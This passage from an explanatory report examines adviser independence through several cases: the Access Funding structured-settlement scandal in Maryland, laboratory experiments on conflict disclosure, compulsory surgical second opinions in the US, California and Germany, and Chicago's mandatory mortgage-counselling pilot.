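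Neither answer would have made Smith an acceptable adviser. Maryland required the seller to engage the adviser, so his letters did not meet the requirement if the sellers had never hired him. If they had, he owed them a lawyer's loyalty, which is hard to reconcile with telling the sales team that a client wanted to cancel. The dispute was only about which authority could act against him. Rules that rely on lawyers as advisers can easily leave the regulator that understands the transaction without power over the lawyer.

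### Settlements, convictions and payments

The federal settlements totaled $105,000, while the state put the sellers' losses at $17 million or more. CFPB's *Access Funding, LLC; Access Holding, LLC; Reliance Funding, LLC; Lee Jundanian*, the regulator's history of the case, gives the terms. In November 2021 Smith agreed to give up $40,000, pay a $10,000 penalty and leave the industry permanently. In December, Access Funding, its parent company, Boghosian and the former chief executive Lee Jundanian together agreed to give up $40,000 and pay a $10,000 penalty. Michael Borkowski, another executive, accepted a $5,000 penalty in May 2022.

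The parties negotiated these sums before any court had ruled on the claims. In the CFPB's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order Against Access Funding, LLC* (2021), the company and the two executives neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order bans them, but not their competitors, from referring a seller to "a specific individual or for-profit entity" for advice about a sale. The company and executives can presumably still tell a seller to find a lawyer, or mention a non-profit legal clinic.

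In November 2022, after a trial in Baltimore, a criminal court convicted Boghosian, Smith and Sud of a theft scheme and conspiracy involving 94 sellers. The Maryland Attorney General's announcement, *Former Access Funding Chief Operating Officer and Two Lawyers Convicted of Theft* (2022), says that Smith secretly received kickbacks through Sud when Access Funding obtained his clients' payments. He therefore had a direct interest in the sales going ahead, whatever he charged for his letters.

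Sellers had also sued on their own behalf. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that a class settlement entitled them to about $750,000, roughly 4% of the losses the state claimed. The trial judge had accepted that this settlement would also limit what the state and the CFPB could recover. Maryland's highest court reversed the approval of the settlement in March 2020, according to *Court of Appeals ruling upholds Consumer Protection Division's authority* (2020) by the Public Justice Center, a legal charity that had filed briefs supporting the state.

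The December 2021 settlement opened another source of compensation for victims, the CFPB's Civil Penalty Fund, which pools penalties from many cases. In November 2024, the CFPB mailed notices to identified sellers, some of whom had sold their settlements in 2013. It set a claims deadline of March 2025 and scheduled payments from then until August 2026.

### Why court approval did not catch it

Maryland judges could refuse a sale, while the adviser could only explain it, but they approved at least 158 of Access Funding's roughly 189 petitions. The state blamed this mainly on what the company hid from the judges. The petitions often left out the seller's cognitive impairment. They also omitted the cash advances and the sellers' signed promise to "cooperate fully" in getting the court's approval. With them came a letter in which Smith said that the seller "understood every aspect of the transaction".

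The procedure made these things hard to discover. In court, the buyer and the seller asked for the same result, so nobody argued against the petition. Judges generally did not require sellers to appear. From July 2013 the company seems to have filed all its petitions in Prince George's County, although most of its sellers lived in Baltimore. The state suspected that the company chose this court because it could steer its cases to a particular judge who would act quickly and not ask to see the seller.

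Deception is only part of the explanation, though. The petitions stated how much cash the seller was supposed to receive, so a judge could have questioned the price without knowing anything about Smith. Smith's name also appeared in all of the roughly 180 Maryland filings over two years. A judge who kept seeing his form letter attached to petitions from the same buyer had some reason to ask how all those sellers had found him.

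Nobody asked S.K. why he was accepting less than a third of what an investor would pay. Having two safeguards seems to have made each look unnecessary. A judge could assume that a lawyer had already gone through the terms with the seller, and Smith could leave it to the judge to decide whether the sale was in the seller's best interest.

Maryland has since tightened the test. The version Hollander quoted in 2021 requires a sale to be necessary, reasonable *and* appropriate, in the seller's best interest, and on terms fair to everyone. That gives a judge less room to approve a bad price, but the judge still depends on someone else for information about the seller. Beaver (2026), in *I Believe John Oliver Was Too Kind to 'Cash Now' Predators*, still thinks current laws largely fail to protect accident victims from these buyers.

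### What makes an adviser independent

An independent adviser should be chosen by the client, have no tie to the interested party, and earn the same whatever the client decides. Competence, access to the facts and liability for bad advice also matter, though they are not strictly about loyalty. An adviser who lacks the facts, for example, has to rely on the interested party's version of the deal.

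British law differs on the same questions. Section 203 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 defines the "relevant independent adviser" whom a worker must consult before signing a settlement agreement. The table compares that section with the Maryland law that applied to Access Funding.

| Question | Maryland, 2013–15 | Section 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | No affiliation with the buyer | Must not work for the employer or act for it in the matter |
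| Pay | The buyer may not pay, and the fee may not depend on the sale | No general rule, and employers commonly pay |
| Choice | The seller must engage the adviser | No rule on who suggests the adviser |
| Competence | A licensed professional | A lawyer, or a union or advice-centre worker certified as competent |
| Facts about the client | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Liability | No specific rule | The adviser must have insurance or a professional indemnity |

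Maryland's definition is stricter than section 203 on almost every question of loyalty. A lifelong friend of the employer's chief operating officer could satisfy section 203 if the friend was not working for the employer in the matter. The state's lawyers thought Smith failed to meet Maryland's definition in three ways, yet he advised on 155 sales. The definition had little effect because nobody checked the letters in which Smith certified his own independence.

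Its rule on pay may also have been counterproductive. People who sell their compensation usually have little cash until the sale completes. If the buyer can't pay the adviser, the fee will probably come out of the sale price, as Smith's did. He said that clients owed him $250 even if they backed out, but someone who urgently needs money and doesn't get it is unlikely to pay. In practice the adviser is then paid only if the sale goes through, much as pension advisers were under contingent charging. If a British employer pays the worker's lawyer a fixed fee whether or not the worker signs, the lawyer has less reason to approve a bad deal, but section 203 does not require this arrangement.

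Even an adviser whose fee is guaranteed can depend on the buyer for future clients. At $250 each, Smith's 155 letters would have earned him about $38,750. If he had talked half of those sellers out of their deals, he might still have collected the fees, but Access Funding would have been unlikely to keep sending him clients. Solicitors who advise sureties face similar pressure when they depend on referrals. The CFPB's ban on steering addresses this pressure directly, and for a business that handles hundreds of sales, it is probably more useful than a rule about who pays.

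Many sellers don't know a lawyer, and if referrals were banned, they might struggle to find one who would do the work for $250. A court or a bar association could keep a list and assign advisers in turn, so that no buyer could reward an agreeable adviser with more work. Sellers would lose some freedom of choice, but the sellers in Baltimore had made little use of it. Boghosian testified that Smith became the default for anyone who asked for a name or couldn't find a lawyer on their own.

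The lack of a rule about which facts the adviser had to give the seller probably mattered more than anything in the definition. The most useful thing an adviser could have told S.K. was that investors were paying three times as much for the same payments. Deon Hayes, a seller who gave evidence to the CFPB, did get a competing offer. He mentioned it to Scott Blumenfeld, a lawyer who had called him to help with the sale. By Hayes's account, Blumenfeld told him to stay with Access Funding because it had already given him some money. Requiring the adviser to get one outside quote would be cheap, and a judge could easily check that it had been done.

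Section 203 is better on liability because it requires insurance or an indemnity against the worker's loss from bad advice, so a worker with a good claim should be able to collect. In Maryland, two sellers brought class claims, including negligence and fraud, against Smith, his law firm and others, according to Maryland Courts. Professional insurance usually excludes fraud, however, so it protects clients less against dishonest advice than against careless advice.

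### Whether it helps to disclose the conflict

Lawmakers often allow an adviser with a conflict of interest to continue if the client knows about it. In his letters, Smith instead denied having a conflict, stating that he was neither affiliated with the buyer nor paid by it. Experiments on disclosure suggest that an honest letter could have made things worse for his clients instead of protecting them.

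In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate the value of jars of coins. These estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for more accurate estimates. Each received a suggestion from another student, the adviser, who could examine the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. The experimenters told only some of the estimators that their adviser earned more for a high estimate.

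| How the adviser was paid | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| For high estimates, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| For high estimates, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical, but it also made the advisers exaggerate more. The advisers' suggestions rose by about $4, while the estimators increased their discount by less than $3. As a result, the estimators did worse when they knew about the conflict, and the advisers did better. Cain and his co-authors suggested two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. An adviser who expects the client to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate, and may also feel that it is acceptable to mislead a client who has been warned.

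The same researchers found similar effects in later experiments, but other researchers have had mixed results. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) used a different advice game and found that disclosing the adviser's interests neither hurt nor helped. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure worked better when clients could punish a biased adviser. All of these experiments were laboratory games with small stakes, and the players had no urgent need for money or personal ties to the adviser. The experiments are good evidence that disclosure can backfire, but they are of little use for estimating how often it does.

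*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) is closer to the problem in Maryland. People who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The steelworker who didn't want an "awkward position" with his pension adviser had much the same worry. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. A client on a three-way call with Smith and an Access Funding salesperson had neither advantage.

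Disclosure looks more promising when advisers can still avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it. On this evidence, a Maryland adviser should have to tell the judge, as well as the client, about every tie to the buyer and every earlier referral. An 18-year-old who needs cash may not understand why it matters that his lawyer is a friend of the buyer, but a judge would understand and could refuse the sale.

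## Compulsory second opinions before surgery

A surgeon who recommends an operation usually earns a fee for performing it, and few patients can judge whether they need the surgery. From 1972, some American health plans responded by sending patients to a second surgeon before the operation. A health plan saves money when a patient decides against surgery, so its interest is opposite to that of Access Funding, which gained whenever a seller agreed to a deal.

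### How the American programmes worked

Dr Eugene McCarthy started the first national second-opinion programme in New York as a joint venture between a university and a union benefit fund, according to *State Evaluation of Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. Massachusetts and Michigan made second opinions compulsory in 1976 for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. By 1990, 14 states had done so.

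The inspectors compared the 14 states' rules in a companion report, HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*. All the programmes applied to elective surgery, meaning operations that doctors can schedule in advance. Oregon covered every elective operation that required a hospital stay. The other 13 states each listed between two and 27 procedures. All 13 included hysterectomy, and 12 included removing the tonsils or adenoids.

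Seven states accepted second opinions only from doctors on a state panel, and the other seven had no panel. Eleven restricted business ties between the first and second doctors, but Missouri and Tennessee placed no restrictions on the second doctor. Six states let the second doctor perform the operation, which gave that doctor an incentive to confirm the need for it.

Medicaid paid for the consultation, and Wisconsin's evaluators counted the fees among the programme's costs. In ten states, a patient who skipped the second opinion lost all cover for the operation.

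A second opinion that doesn't support the first recommendation is called a non-confirmation. In nine states, Medicaid still paid for the operation after a non-confirmation if the patient wanted it, so the second opinion was only advice. The other five states refused to pay. Few Medicaid patients could afford surgery themselves, so the second doctor in those states in effect decided whether they could have it.

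### Early savings and the sentinel effect

In 1974 McCarthy reported that 18.7% of second opinions did not confirm the first, and that the programme saved $2.63 for every dollar it spent. Congress was looking for ways to contain the cost of public health insurance, and a House subcommittee held hearings on unnecessary surgery. In 1978 the government introduced voluntary second opinions in Medicare, the public insurance for older people.

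Abt Associates, a research firm, then evaluated a voluntary Medicare programme and the compulsory one in Massachusetts. It found that the Massachusetts programme reduced the number of operations by 20% and saved about $1 million a year. It concluded that voluntary programmes could not save money, because too few patients used them.

The inspectors attribute the success of compulsory programmes to the sentinel effect. A surgeon who knows that a colleague will check every recommendation proposes fewer doubtful operations. (A mortgage lender that expects an outside counsellor to read its loans has a similar reason to be careful.) Under a voluntary programme, most patients never ask for a second opinion, so surgeons have little reason to expect one.

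In 1990, second doctors in Michigan did not confirm 10.6% of proposed operations, the highest rate among the eight states with recent figures, and half of the patients concerned had the operation anyway. By a rough calculation, the second doctors' objections can therefore have prevented only about 5% of proposed operations, or about 9% at McCarthy's higher non-confirmation rate. If Massachusetts really had 20% fewer operations, most of the fall probably had causes other than patients following a negative second opinion.

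Compulsory second opinions may save money through the sentinel effect, in which doctors recommend fewer operations because they know their advice will be reviewed, but inconvenience may also contribute. California's workers' compensation commission, CHSWC (2007), notes that in earlier studies about a third of patients did not complete the second-opinion process. Some of the savings came from these patients, who may have needed the operation but never went to a second appointment.

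Lindsey and Newhouse (1990) reviewed the research and found that every study had at least one serious weakness. Some lacked an appropriate control group, so it was unclear how many operations surgeons would have performed without the programme. Some defined costs and outcomes too narrowly. Counting the price of an avoided operation, but not the drugs and appointments that replace it, exaggerates the saving. Others were too short or too small to detect changes in a general population. Lindsey and Newhouse concluded that the value of second-opinion programmes was "an open question", and that judgement applies to the 20% figure as well.

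### What a non-confirmation proves

McCarthy's 18.7% measures how often the second doctor disagreed with the first. It isn't necessarily the share of operations that patients didn't need, because the second doctor may be wrong.

Suppose, with invented figures, that surgeons recommend 1,000 operations, of which 50 are unnecessary. The second doctors reject 80% of the unnecessary operations and only 10% of the necessary ones. That makes 40 correct rejections and 95 mistaken ones. The non-confirmation rate is 13.5%, but about 70% of the patients whose operations were not confirmed needed surgery. Mistakes outnumber correct rejections because most of the operations were necessary.

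Many decisions about elective surgery also have no single right answer. Whether a hysterectomy is worthwhile for a benign condition depends partly on how much the symptoms bother the patient, and two competent surgeons can weigh that differently.

The non-confirmation rate also seems to vary with whether the state will still pay for the surgery. In 1990 it ranged from 0.59% in Oregon to 10.6% in Michigan. The five states with the highest rates all paid for surgery after a non-confirmation, while the three with the lowest rates, Oregon, Colorado and Minnesota, refused to. Perhaps doctors hesitate to object when their objection will stop the operation. Or perhaps the threat of losing payment makes the first surgeon more careful, so that fewer doubtful cases reach the second. The figures cover only eight states, with different lists of operations, so they can't establish the cause. Nor do they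 show that Michigan's surgeons were 18 times as likely as Oregon's to recommend needless surgery.

### Why the states and the inspectors lost interest

Michigan ended its programme in 1990, partly because half of the patients whose second opinion did not confirm the need for surgery had the operation anyway. Only about 13% of British pension clients transferred against advice, but they had heard from one adviser, who told them to stay. The Michigan patients had heard from two doctors who disagreed, and the one in favour of surgery was often the one they already knew. It isn't obvious that these patients were wrong to go ahead, or that the programme failed, since the other half changed course.

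Michigan had a separate system for reviewing hospital admissions, which had found only about 3% of the operations it examined unnecessary. Officials expected this system alone to control surgery just as well, at lower cost. They thought doctors had become used to having colleagues review their work since 1976.

Evaluations elsewhere reached different conclusions. Colorado judged its programme worthwhile because Medicaid patients had two common operations less often than a comparable group outside Medicaid. Wisconsin's programme saved money in 1981 and broke even in 1985. By 1990 it was still reducing the number of operations, but second opinions saved more than they cost for only one of the two procedures studied by then.

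The inspectors changed their minds too. In 1983 they had recommended compulsory second opinions throughout Medicaid and Medicare, and estimated that this would save $157 million a year. The agency that ran both programmes wanted more analysis first. In 1986 it proposed a rule that would have made every state's Medicaid programme require second opinions for at least ten common operations, unless the state had an equally effective alternative. It never finalised the rule. In the early 1990s the inspectors supported dropping the proposal, saying that few states had evaluated their programmes and the results were inconclusive. By then 34 states and the District of Columbia relied on precertification instead, in which the state's own reviewer decides before treatment whether it is appropriate. Of those 34 states, 22 had considered compulsory second opinions, but only two planned to introduce them.

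Private insurers had also stopped selling second opinions as a separate product. They told the inspectors that large savings were no longer possible because second doctors now confirmed nearly every recommendation. But a high confirmation rate could mean either that the check is useless or that it is working very well. If the sentinel effect works, surgeons stop proposing doubtful operations, and the second doctor has little left to reject.

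Washington state's workers' compensation system used to review requests for MRI scans before paying for them. The reviewers rejected only 2% of requests, and the reviews cost twice as much as they saved on the rejected scans, so the state dropped them in 1999. CHSWC reports that the number of spinal scans, which had been growing by about 3% a year, jumped from 9,357 in 1999 to 11,476 in 2000. Some of the extra scans may have been useful, and evidence about scans may not apply to surgery. But the timing suggests that the reviews had been deterring far more requests than they rejected. This is better evidence for a sentinel effect than the non-confirmation rates are.

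### California's random draw

In 2003 California introduced a second-opinion process for injured workers whose doctors recommended spinal surgery. Surgery on workers' compensation patients was 60% to 110% more common there than nationally. An employer who objected to an operation could require a second opinion. Workers might reasonably fear that an employer would choose a doctor who rarely recommended surgery, so the state drew a name at random from at least six approved specialists near the worker's home.

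CHSWC commissioned researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, to evaluate the process. Its deadlines and paperwork requirements were so strict that the state rejected more than half of employers' requests on technical grounds. The researchers used the workers in those cases as a comparison group, since their doctors had also recommended surgery and their employers had also objected. The researchers surveyed both groups about a year later.

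| | State process (161 workers) | Rejected requests (129 workers) |
|---|---|---|
| Had spinal surgery | 65% | 64% |
| Second opinion agreed with the first | 70% | 66% |
| Back at work | 24% | 34% |

Only the difference in returning to work was statistically significant, and the researchers suspected that the official process simply took longer. Most workers in the comparison group had also got a second opinion, by agreement with the employer, so the study shows that a compulsory, state-run second opinion did no better than one the parties arranged themselves. It can't show what would have happened without any second opinion. It also can't measure a sentinel effect, because everyone in it already had a recommendation for surgery. The statewide trend is more relevant to that effect. Spinal surgery had begun to fall well before the process started, and the trend didn't change afterwards.

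Random selection removed the employer's influence, but the doctors still had their own leanings. Among the few doctors who had submitted several reports, some seemed to approve nearly every operation and others to reject nearly every one. The samples were small, but if the pattern is real, a worker's chance of surgery depended partly on which doctor was selected. Women were about 50% more likely than men to report a negative second opinion, which the researchers couldn't explain.

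The results also illustrate Lindsey and Newhouse's complaint about outcomes. Workers who had surgery were more likely to say that their backs had improved, but only 27% of them were working, compared with 39% of those who hadn't had surgery. Whether a second opinion that prevents surgery helps the worker therefore depends on whether the outcome measured is back improvement or employment.

CHSWC recommended abolishing the process, or keeping it only as a way for workers to appeal when an insurer refused to pay for surgery.

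### When a second opinion makes the first adviser worse

The sentinel effect relies on advisers behaving better when they expect someone to check their advice. Sah and Loewenstein (2015) tested this in *Conflicted advice and second opinions* and found that the effect depends on who does the checking.

Their experiments resembled the earlier ones with jars of coins. An estimator saw only nine of the 900 dots in a grid, guessed how many of the 900 were filled in, and earned a $5 voucher for a guess within ten of the correct number. The first adviser knew that number, which was 301, and earned $5 if the estimator guessed up to 99 too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. A second adviser, who was paid for accuracy, could study the whole grid but didn't know the answer. Estimators knew how each adviser earned money.

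In the first experiment, with 146 estimators, first advisers who knew that the estimator would also hear from a second adviser overstated the number by 173 on average, compared with 105 for those who had no second adviser or didn't know about one. They also admitted to caring more about their own earnings. Sah and Loewenstein think the second adviser gave them an excuse, because when a client is checking elsewhere, the relationship feels more like a market and the adviser feels less obliged to look after the client.

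The second experiment added a group of estimators who could buy a second opinion for $2. First advisers overstated by 112 when there was no second adviser and by 183 when estimators were certain to get a free second opinion. Just giving estimators the option to buy one raised the overstatement to 173, before anyone had used it.

Even so, the estimators did better with a second opinion. In the first experiment, 48% of those with two advisers were accurate, compared with 29% of those with one. In the second, 44% were accurate with a free second opinion, 40% with an optional one and 22% with none. The unbiased advice more than made up for the extra exaggeration, although those who paid $2 for it ended up with no more money than those who didn't.

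The third experiment varied the quality and price of the second opinion. A good second adviser knew the correct number, and a poor one saw the grid for only ten seconds.

| Second opinion on offer | First adviser's average overstatement | Estimators who bought it | Estimators who were accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 50 cents | 70 | 79% | 80% |
| Good, $3 | 115 | 48% | 46% |
| Poor, 50 cents | 142 | 53% | 16% |
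| Poor, $3 | 157 | 18% | 9% |

First advisers exaggerated least when the second opinion was good and cheap, presumably because it was likely to expose them. This experiment had no group without a second adviser, but their figure of 70 is well below the 112 and 120 that lone advisers averaged in the first two experiments. A good, cheap second opinion therefore probably made the first adviser's advice better than it would have been without one.

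In the fourth experiment, with 632 pairs, neither adviser knew the true number. When the game had one round, a second opinion raised the first adviser's overstatement from 46 to 70. When advisers thought the estimator might return for further rounds or switch to someone else, a second opinion made no significant difference. The statistical evidence that repeat business changed the effect was marginal.

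A compulsory programme with a strong panel resembles the good, cheap second opinion in the experiments, because the second surgeon is qualified, the patient doesn't pay, and the insurer sees the result. Surgeons also depend on future patients and referrals. The experiments therefore fit the sentinel effect better than they first seem to. They are more worrying for voluntary programmes, where a surgeon might feel that patients who could have gone elsewhere have only themselves to blame. They also suggest that offering a weak second opinion can harm the many patients who never obtain it, because the first adviser may feel less obliged to give honest advice and still face no risk of exposure.

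It is uncertain how far these results apply to surgery. In the first three experiments, advisers had to lie to earn more, whereas a surgeon who operates too readily probably believes the operation is justified. The fourth experiment was closer to the surgeon's situation, and its harmful effect was much smaller.

### Germany's right to a second opinion

Since 2015, German law has entitled publicly insured patients to an independent second opinion before certain planned operations, but it does not require them to get one. The Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), which decides which treatments public insurance covers, also chooses the operations for this scheme. The law targets operations whose growing numbers suggest that doctors may be recommending them too freely, according to the G-BA's *Tragende Gründe zum Beschluss des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über eine Änderung der Richtlinie* (2025).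 The G-BA's directive took effect in December 2018 for hysterectomies and tonsil operations, and by the end of 2024 it covered 11 procedures, including knee and hip replacements, spinal surgery and pacemakers.

*Does the second opinion directive in Germany reach the patient?* (May, Könsgen and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. At least ten days before the operation, the doctor who recommends it must tell the patient about the right to a second opinion and where to find an approved second doctor. The patient may then choose one from an online list, at no charge. Approved doctors need at least five years of full-time practice and a further teaching or training qualification, and the doctor who will operate can't give the second opinion. The patient doesn't have to seek a second opinion or follow it. As written, these rules protect the adviser's independence better than most of the American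 programmes did.

Few patients seem to use the scheme. May and her colleagues surveyed 102 patients who were facing one of these operations. About 74% said their doctor had told them of their right to a second opinion, but only 31% knew where to find a doctor approved to give one. The true figures may well be lower, because the study recruited patients through doctors who had agreed to take part. The researchers also interviewed 26 patients. Some had heard about the right only the day before surgery, or after it. One had the impression that the doctor found it "idiotic" to have to mention it. Thirteen had sought a second opinion, but all had gone to another doctor informally rather than through the scheme.

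The same research project surveyed specialists, and 68% said they told patients about the right, 17% said they sometimes did, and 15% said they never did. The *Dokumentation der Rückmeldungen* (2025) of the Innovationsausschuss beim G-BA, the committee that funded the project, reports these figures and concludes that doctors were not applying the directive as intended and had billed for hardly any second opinions under it. The specialists blamed the paperwork and the strict requirements for second doctors. They also thought the directive was failing to prevent unnecessary operations, though this effect was not measured. The samples were not representative.

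There were enough approved doctors for some operations but not for others. KBV (2025), the national association of doctors who treat publicly insured patients, counted 589 approvals for shoulder arthroscopy and 33 for aortic aneurysm surgery at the end of 2024. Seven of its 17 regions had no doctor approved for aneurysm surgery. KBV's annual figures cover approved doctors but not the patients they see, so they can't show whether use has grown or whether surgeons now operate less. Surgeons might recommend fewer operations if they expected another doctor to review their advice, which is known as a sentinel effect. This seems unlikely while they can expect almost no patient to use the scheme.

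After an official evaluation, a G-BA working group spent 13 meetings on changes to the directive's general rules. The August 2025 decision clarified some wording and required future reports to break down the number of approved doctors by region. It did not change the requirements for doctors who give second opinions.

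## Compulsory counselling for mortgage borrowers in Chicago

For 20 weeks, from September 2006 to January 2007, Illinois required riskier mortgage borrowers in part of Chicago to take their loan offers to a housing counsellor, who explained the offer to them and then reported on it to the state. Unlike German surgeons, whose advice will probably go unreviewed, lenders there could be fairly confident that somebody would review their offers. The pilot, known by its bill number, HB 4050, covered only ten zip codes, so economists could compare them with similar neighbourhoods nearby. That comparison is not possible with a rule that covers a whole country, such as section 48.

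### Who had to see a counsellor

Illinois already had laws against predatory lending (imposing unfair or abusive terms on borrowers), but they applied only to loans with particular features, and lenders designed new loans to avoid them. When regulators targeted one kind of loan, lenders switched to loans with a low fixed rate for two or three years and a steep increase afterwards. In 2005 legislators decided to have someone review the borrower and the loan offer together.

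The new law is in the Illinois Code's *Residential Real Property Disclosure Act* (2005). A borrower who is required to get counselling can't waive it, but can choose any agency in the state that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development has certified. The broker or lender pays. Neither side may make a binding commitment until the counsellor has entered findings in a state database. The borrower can then go ahead with the loan, whatever the findings.

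Whether a borrower needed counselling depended on the loan and on their credit score, which runs from 300 to 850.

| Credit score | When counselling was compulsory |
|---|---|
| 620 or below | Always |
| 621 to 650 | If the loan was interest-only, had a rate that could change within three years, needed no proof of income, or was a repeat refinancing within 12 months |
| Any score | If the debt could grow over time, early repayment carried a penalty, or closing costs exceeded 5% |

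The pilot applied only to lenders with a state licence, because Illinois can't regulate federally chartered banks. State-licensed lenders made 64% of the area's mortgages in 2005.

Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues (2014), in *The Effectiveness of Mandatory Mortgage Counseling*, describe sessions that lasted one to two hours and cost the lender $300. The counsellor checked the borrower's income and expenses and warned of common pitfalls, but was not supposed to pick the best mortgage, so the role was mostly to inform. However, the counsellor also had to respond to 12 statements on the database form, including "The borrower cannot afford the loan" and one that the borrower should seek a competing offer.

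This design was more promising than Maryland's rule. The borrower chose the counsellor, and the fee was for the session, so the counsellor had no reason to want the loan to go through. As under *Etridge*, the lender needed a certificate, because nobody could officially record the mortgage without one. But the Chicago counsellor also told the lender's regulator what was wrong with the loan.

### What the counsellors found

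Over the 20 weeks, 41 counsellors at 11 agencies saw about 1,200 borrowers, three-quarters of whom were refinancing a home they already owned. Housing Action Illinois' *Findings from the HB 4050 Predatory Lending Database Pilot Program* (2007), which the agencies produced together, reports that more than half of the borrowers could not afford their loan or could barely afford it. About 9% of the loans showed signs of fraud. Another 22% had interest rates that the agencies considered above market. Those rates averaged 9.2%, when ordinary fixed-rate mortgages cost a little over 6%. Counsellors found problems with all but 12% of the loans.

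Most borrowers with adjustable-rate loans were surprised to learn that their rate could change. Their brokers had called it "fixed" without saying that it was fixed for only one to three years. Counsellors also found that nearly 90% of "stated income" loans, for which the lender doesn't verify the borrower's income, overstated that income. When one counsellor raised this with a broker, the broker proudly replied that this was the purpose of such a loan.

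The agencies had to make up some of these standards themselves, because the regulator refused to define terms such as "affordability". They called a loan unaffordable if housing costs and other debts took more than 45% of gross income, and nearly unaffordable if they took between 40% and 45%. The agencies also earned fees from the programme and wanted a say in its future. But the misunderstanding about adjustable rates doesn't depend on any of these thresholds, and an hour with an outsider ought to be enough to correct it.

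### Comparing the pilot area with similar neighbourhoods

The American market for subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records, was starting to collapse at the time of the pilot, so comparing loans made before and during it would be misleading. Researchers can correct for this using difference-in-differences, which means measuring the change in the area with the new rule and subtracting the change over the same period in a similar area without it. The method assumes that both areas would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

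*Predatory Lending and the Subprime Crisis* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2013) compared the pilot area with 12 other Chicago zip codes that had similar incomes, unemployment, poverty rates and shares of minority residents. The regulator could plausibly have chosen those 12 instead. Tying the rule to a property's location also makes it hard to avoid, because a lender can't change the location as it can the terms of a loan.

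The figures for loans from state-licensed lenders show how the method works. A loan counts as in default if, within 18 months, the borrower was at least 90 days behind on payments or the lender had begun foreclosure.

| | Loans made before the pilot | Loans made during the pilot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot area | 18.4% defaulted | 24.7% defaulted | +6.3 points |
| Similar zip codes | 18.7% defaulted | 28.5% defaulted | +9.8 points |

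Defaults rose in the pilot area after counselling became compulsory, but by 3.5 points less than in the similar zip codes. The economists then adjusted for differences such as credit scores. They also built a second comparison group by matching each loan in the pilot area with the most similar one made elsewhere in Chicago in the same month.

### Fewer loans and fewer defaults

At state-licensed lenders in the pilot area, monthly applications fell by 51% and new mortgages by 61%, compared with 14% and 17% in the similar zip codes. Exempt banks did not make up for the lost lending. Of the 89 state-licensed lenders that had been active in the area, only 46 kept lending there, and those that left had made somewhat riskier loans.

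The same five economists have published two estimates of the change in defaults. In *Do Financial Counseling Mandates Improve Mortgage Choice and Performance?* (2009), Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues found that defaults among low-score borrowers, all of whom had to get counselling, were about 4.5 percentage points lower than among similar borrowers elsewhere. Before the pilot, about 17% of such borrowers had defaulted. The improvement was about as large when they looked only at lenders that had stayed in the area.

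The 2013 paper reports a 6 to 7 percentage point improvement in the default rate, from a base of about 27%, for borrowers with low credit scores who used state-licensed lenders. The improvement was smaller and not statistically significant among lenders that had stayed, so the economists attributed it to bad lenders leaving. They found no clear effect on defaults across all borrowers and lenders.

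The papers differ partly because they use different definitions of covered loans and of lenders that stayed. In 2009 the economists treated every loan in the ten zip codes as covered by the pilot, including loans from exempt banks. In 2013 they counted only loans from state-licensed lenders, which is more accurate, but this required matching two databases, and many loans were lost in the process. They also changed the test for whether a lender had stayed. Both versions required at least one loan every month. The earlier one also required about one loan a week, and only nine subprime lenders passed. The later one instead required a lender to maintain at least a tenth of its previous lending, and many more passed.

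The results conflict less than the two summaries suggest. Among lenders that stayed, the 2013 estimates still show default rates 2.6 to 4.7 percentage points lower than in the matched loans, but the margin of error is roughly 7 points either way, too wide to confirm or rule out the 2009 result. The headline figure of 6 to 7 points also depends on using the matched loans. Measured against the 12 similar zip codes, it is 4 to 5 points and at best marginally significant. The pilot probably reduced defaults among the riskiest borrowers. The departure of bad lenders probably explains a good part of that reduction, but the evidence doesn't show that it explains all of it.

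### Why review seems to have mattered more than advice

Counselling seems to have changed loan choices because borrowers wanted to avoid the sessions, rather than because the sessions informed them. Borrowers with credit scores of 620 or below had to attend whichever loan they chose, and at the lenders that stayed in the market, they kept choosing the same types of loan. Borrowers with scores of 621 to 650 could avoid counselling by choosing a safer loan, and many did. Their use of the loan types that triggered counselling only for them fell by 6 to 7 percentage points. Borrowers with scores above 650 had no reason to avoid those loans and did not use them less, but they took fewer of the loans that triggered counselling for everyone.

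In *Financial Education versus Costly Counseling*, the journal version of the 2014 paper, Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues (2020) estimate that risky loans fell by 10% to 40% among borrowers who could avoid counselling. The shift to safer loans that the state wanted occurred only among people who never saw a counsellor. The economists infer that borrowers found counselling a burden. That is plausible, but brokers also had a reason to steer customers away from loans that required $300 counselling from an outsider, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

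The people who attended gained little in negotiation. On average they borrowed about $1,500 less, but those who used the remaining lenders did not get lower interest rates. They also did not turn down more offers than before, even though counsellors had told most of them that they could barely afford the loan or could not afford it at all.

The timing may explain much of this. Many sessions took place only a few days before the borrower was due to sign, especially when the borrower was refinancing to raise cash. Someone who needs the money for other bills can't easily start again. Finding a new lender also meant another counselling session, so the rule discouraged borrowers from shopping around, which was one of the counsellors' most useful recommendations.

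Lenders reacted more strongly. The subprime lenders that stayed raised their rejection rate from about 30% to 50% in the six months before the pilot began, when no counsellor had yet seen a single loan. They also made fewer loans without proof of income, presumably because counsellors would ask for the documents. This looks like the sentinel effect in surgery. The economists tested whether the $300 fee was the real reason for the rejections, in which case lenders should have turned away small loans most often, and found no sign of it. (Some brokers collected the $300 from the borrower anyway, which was illegal.)

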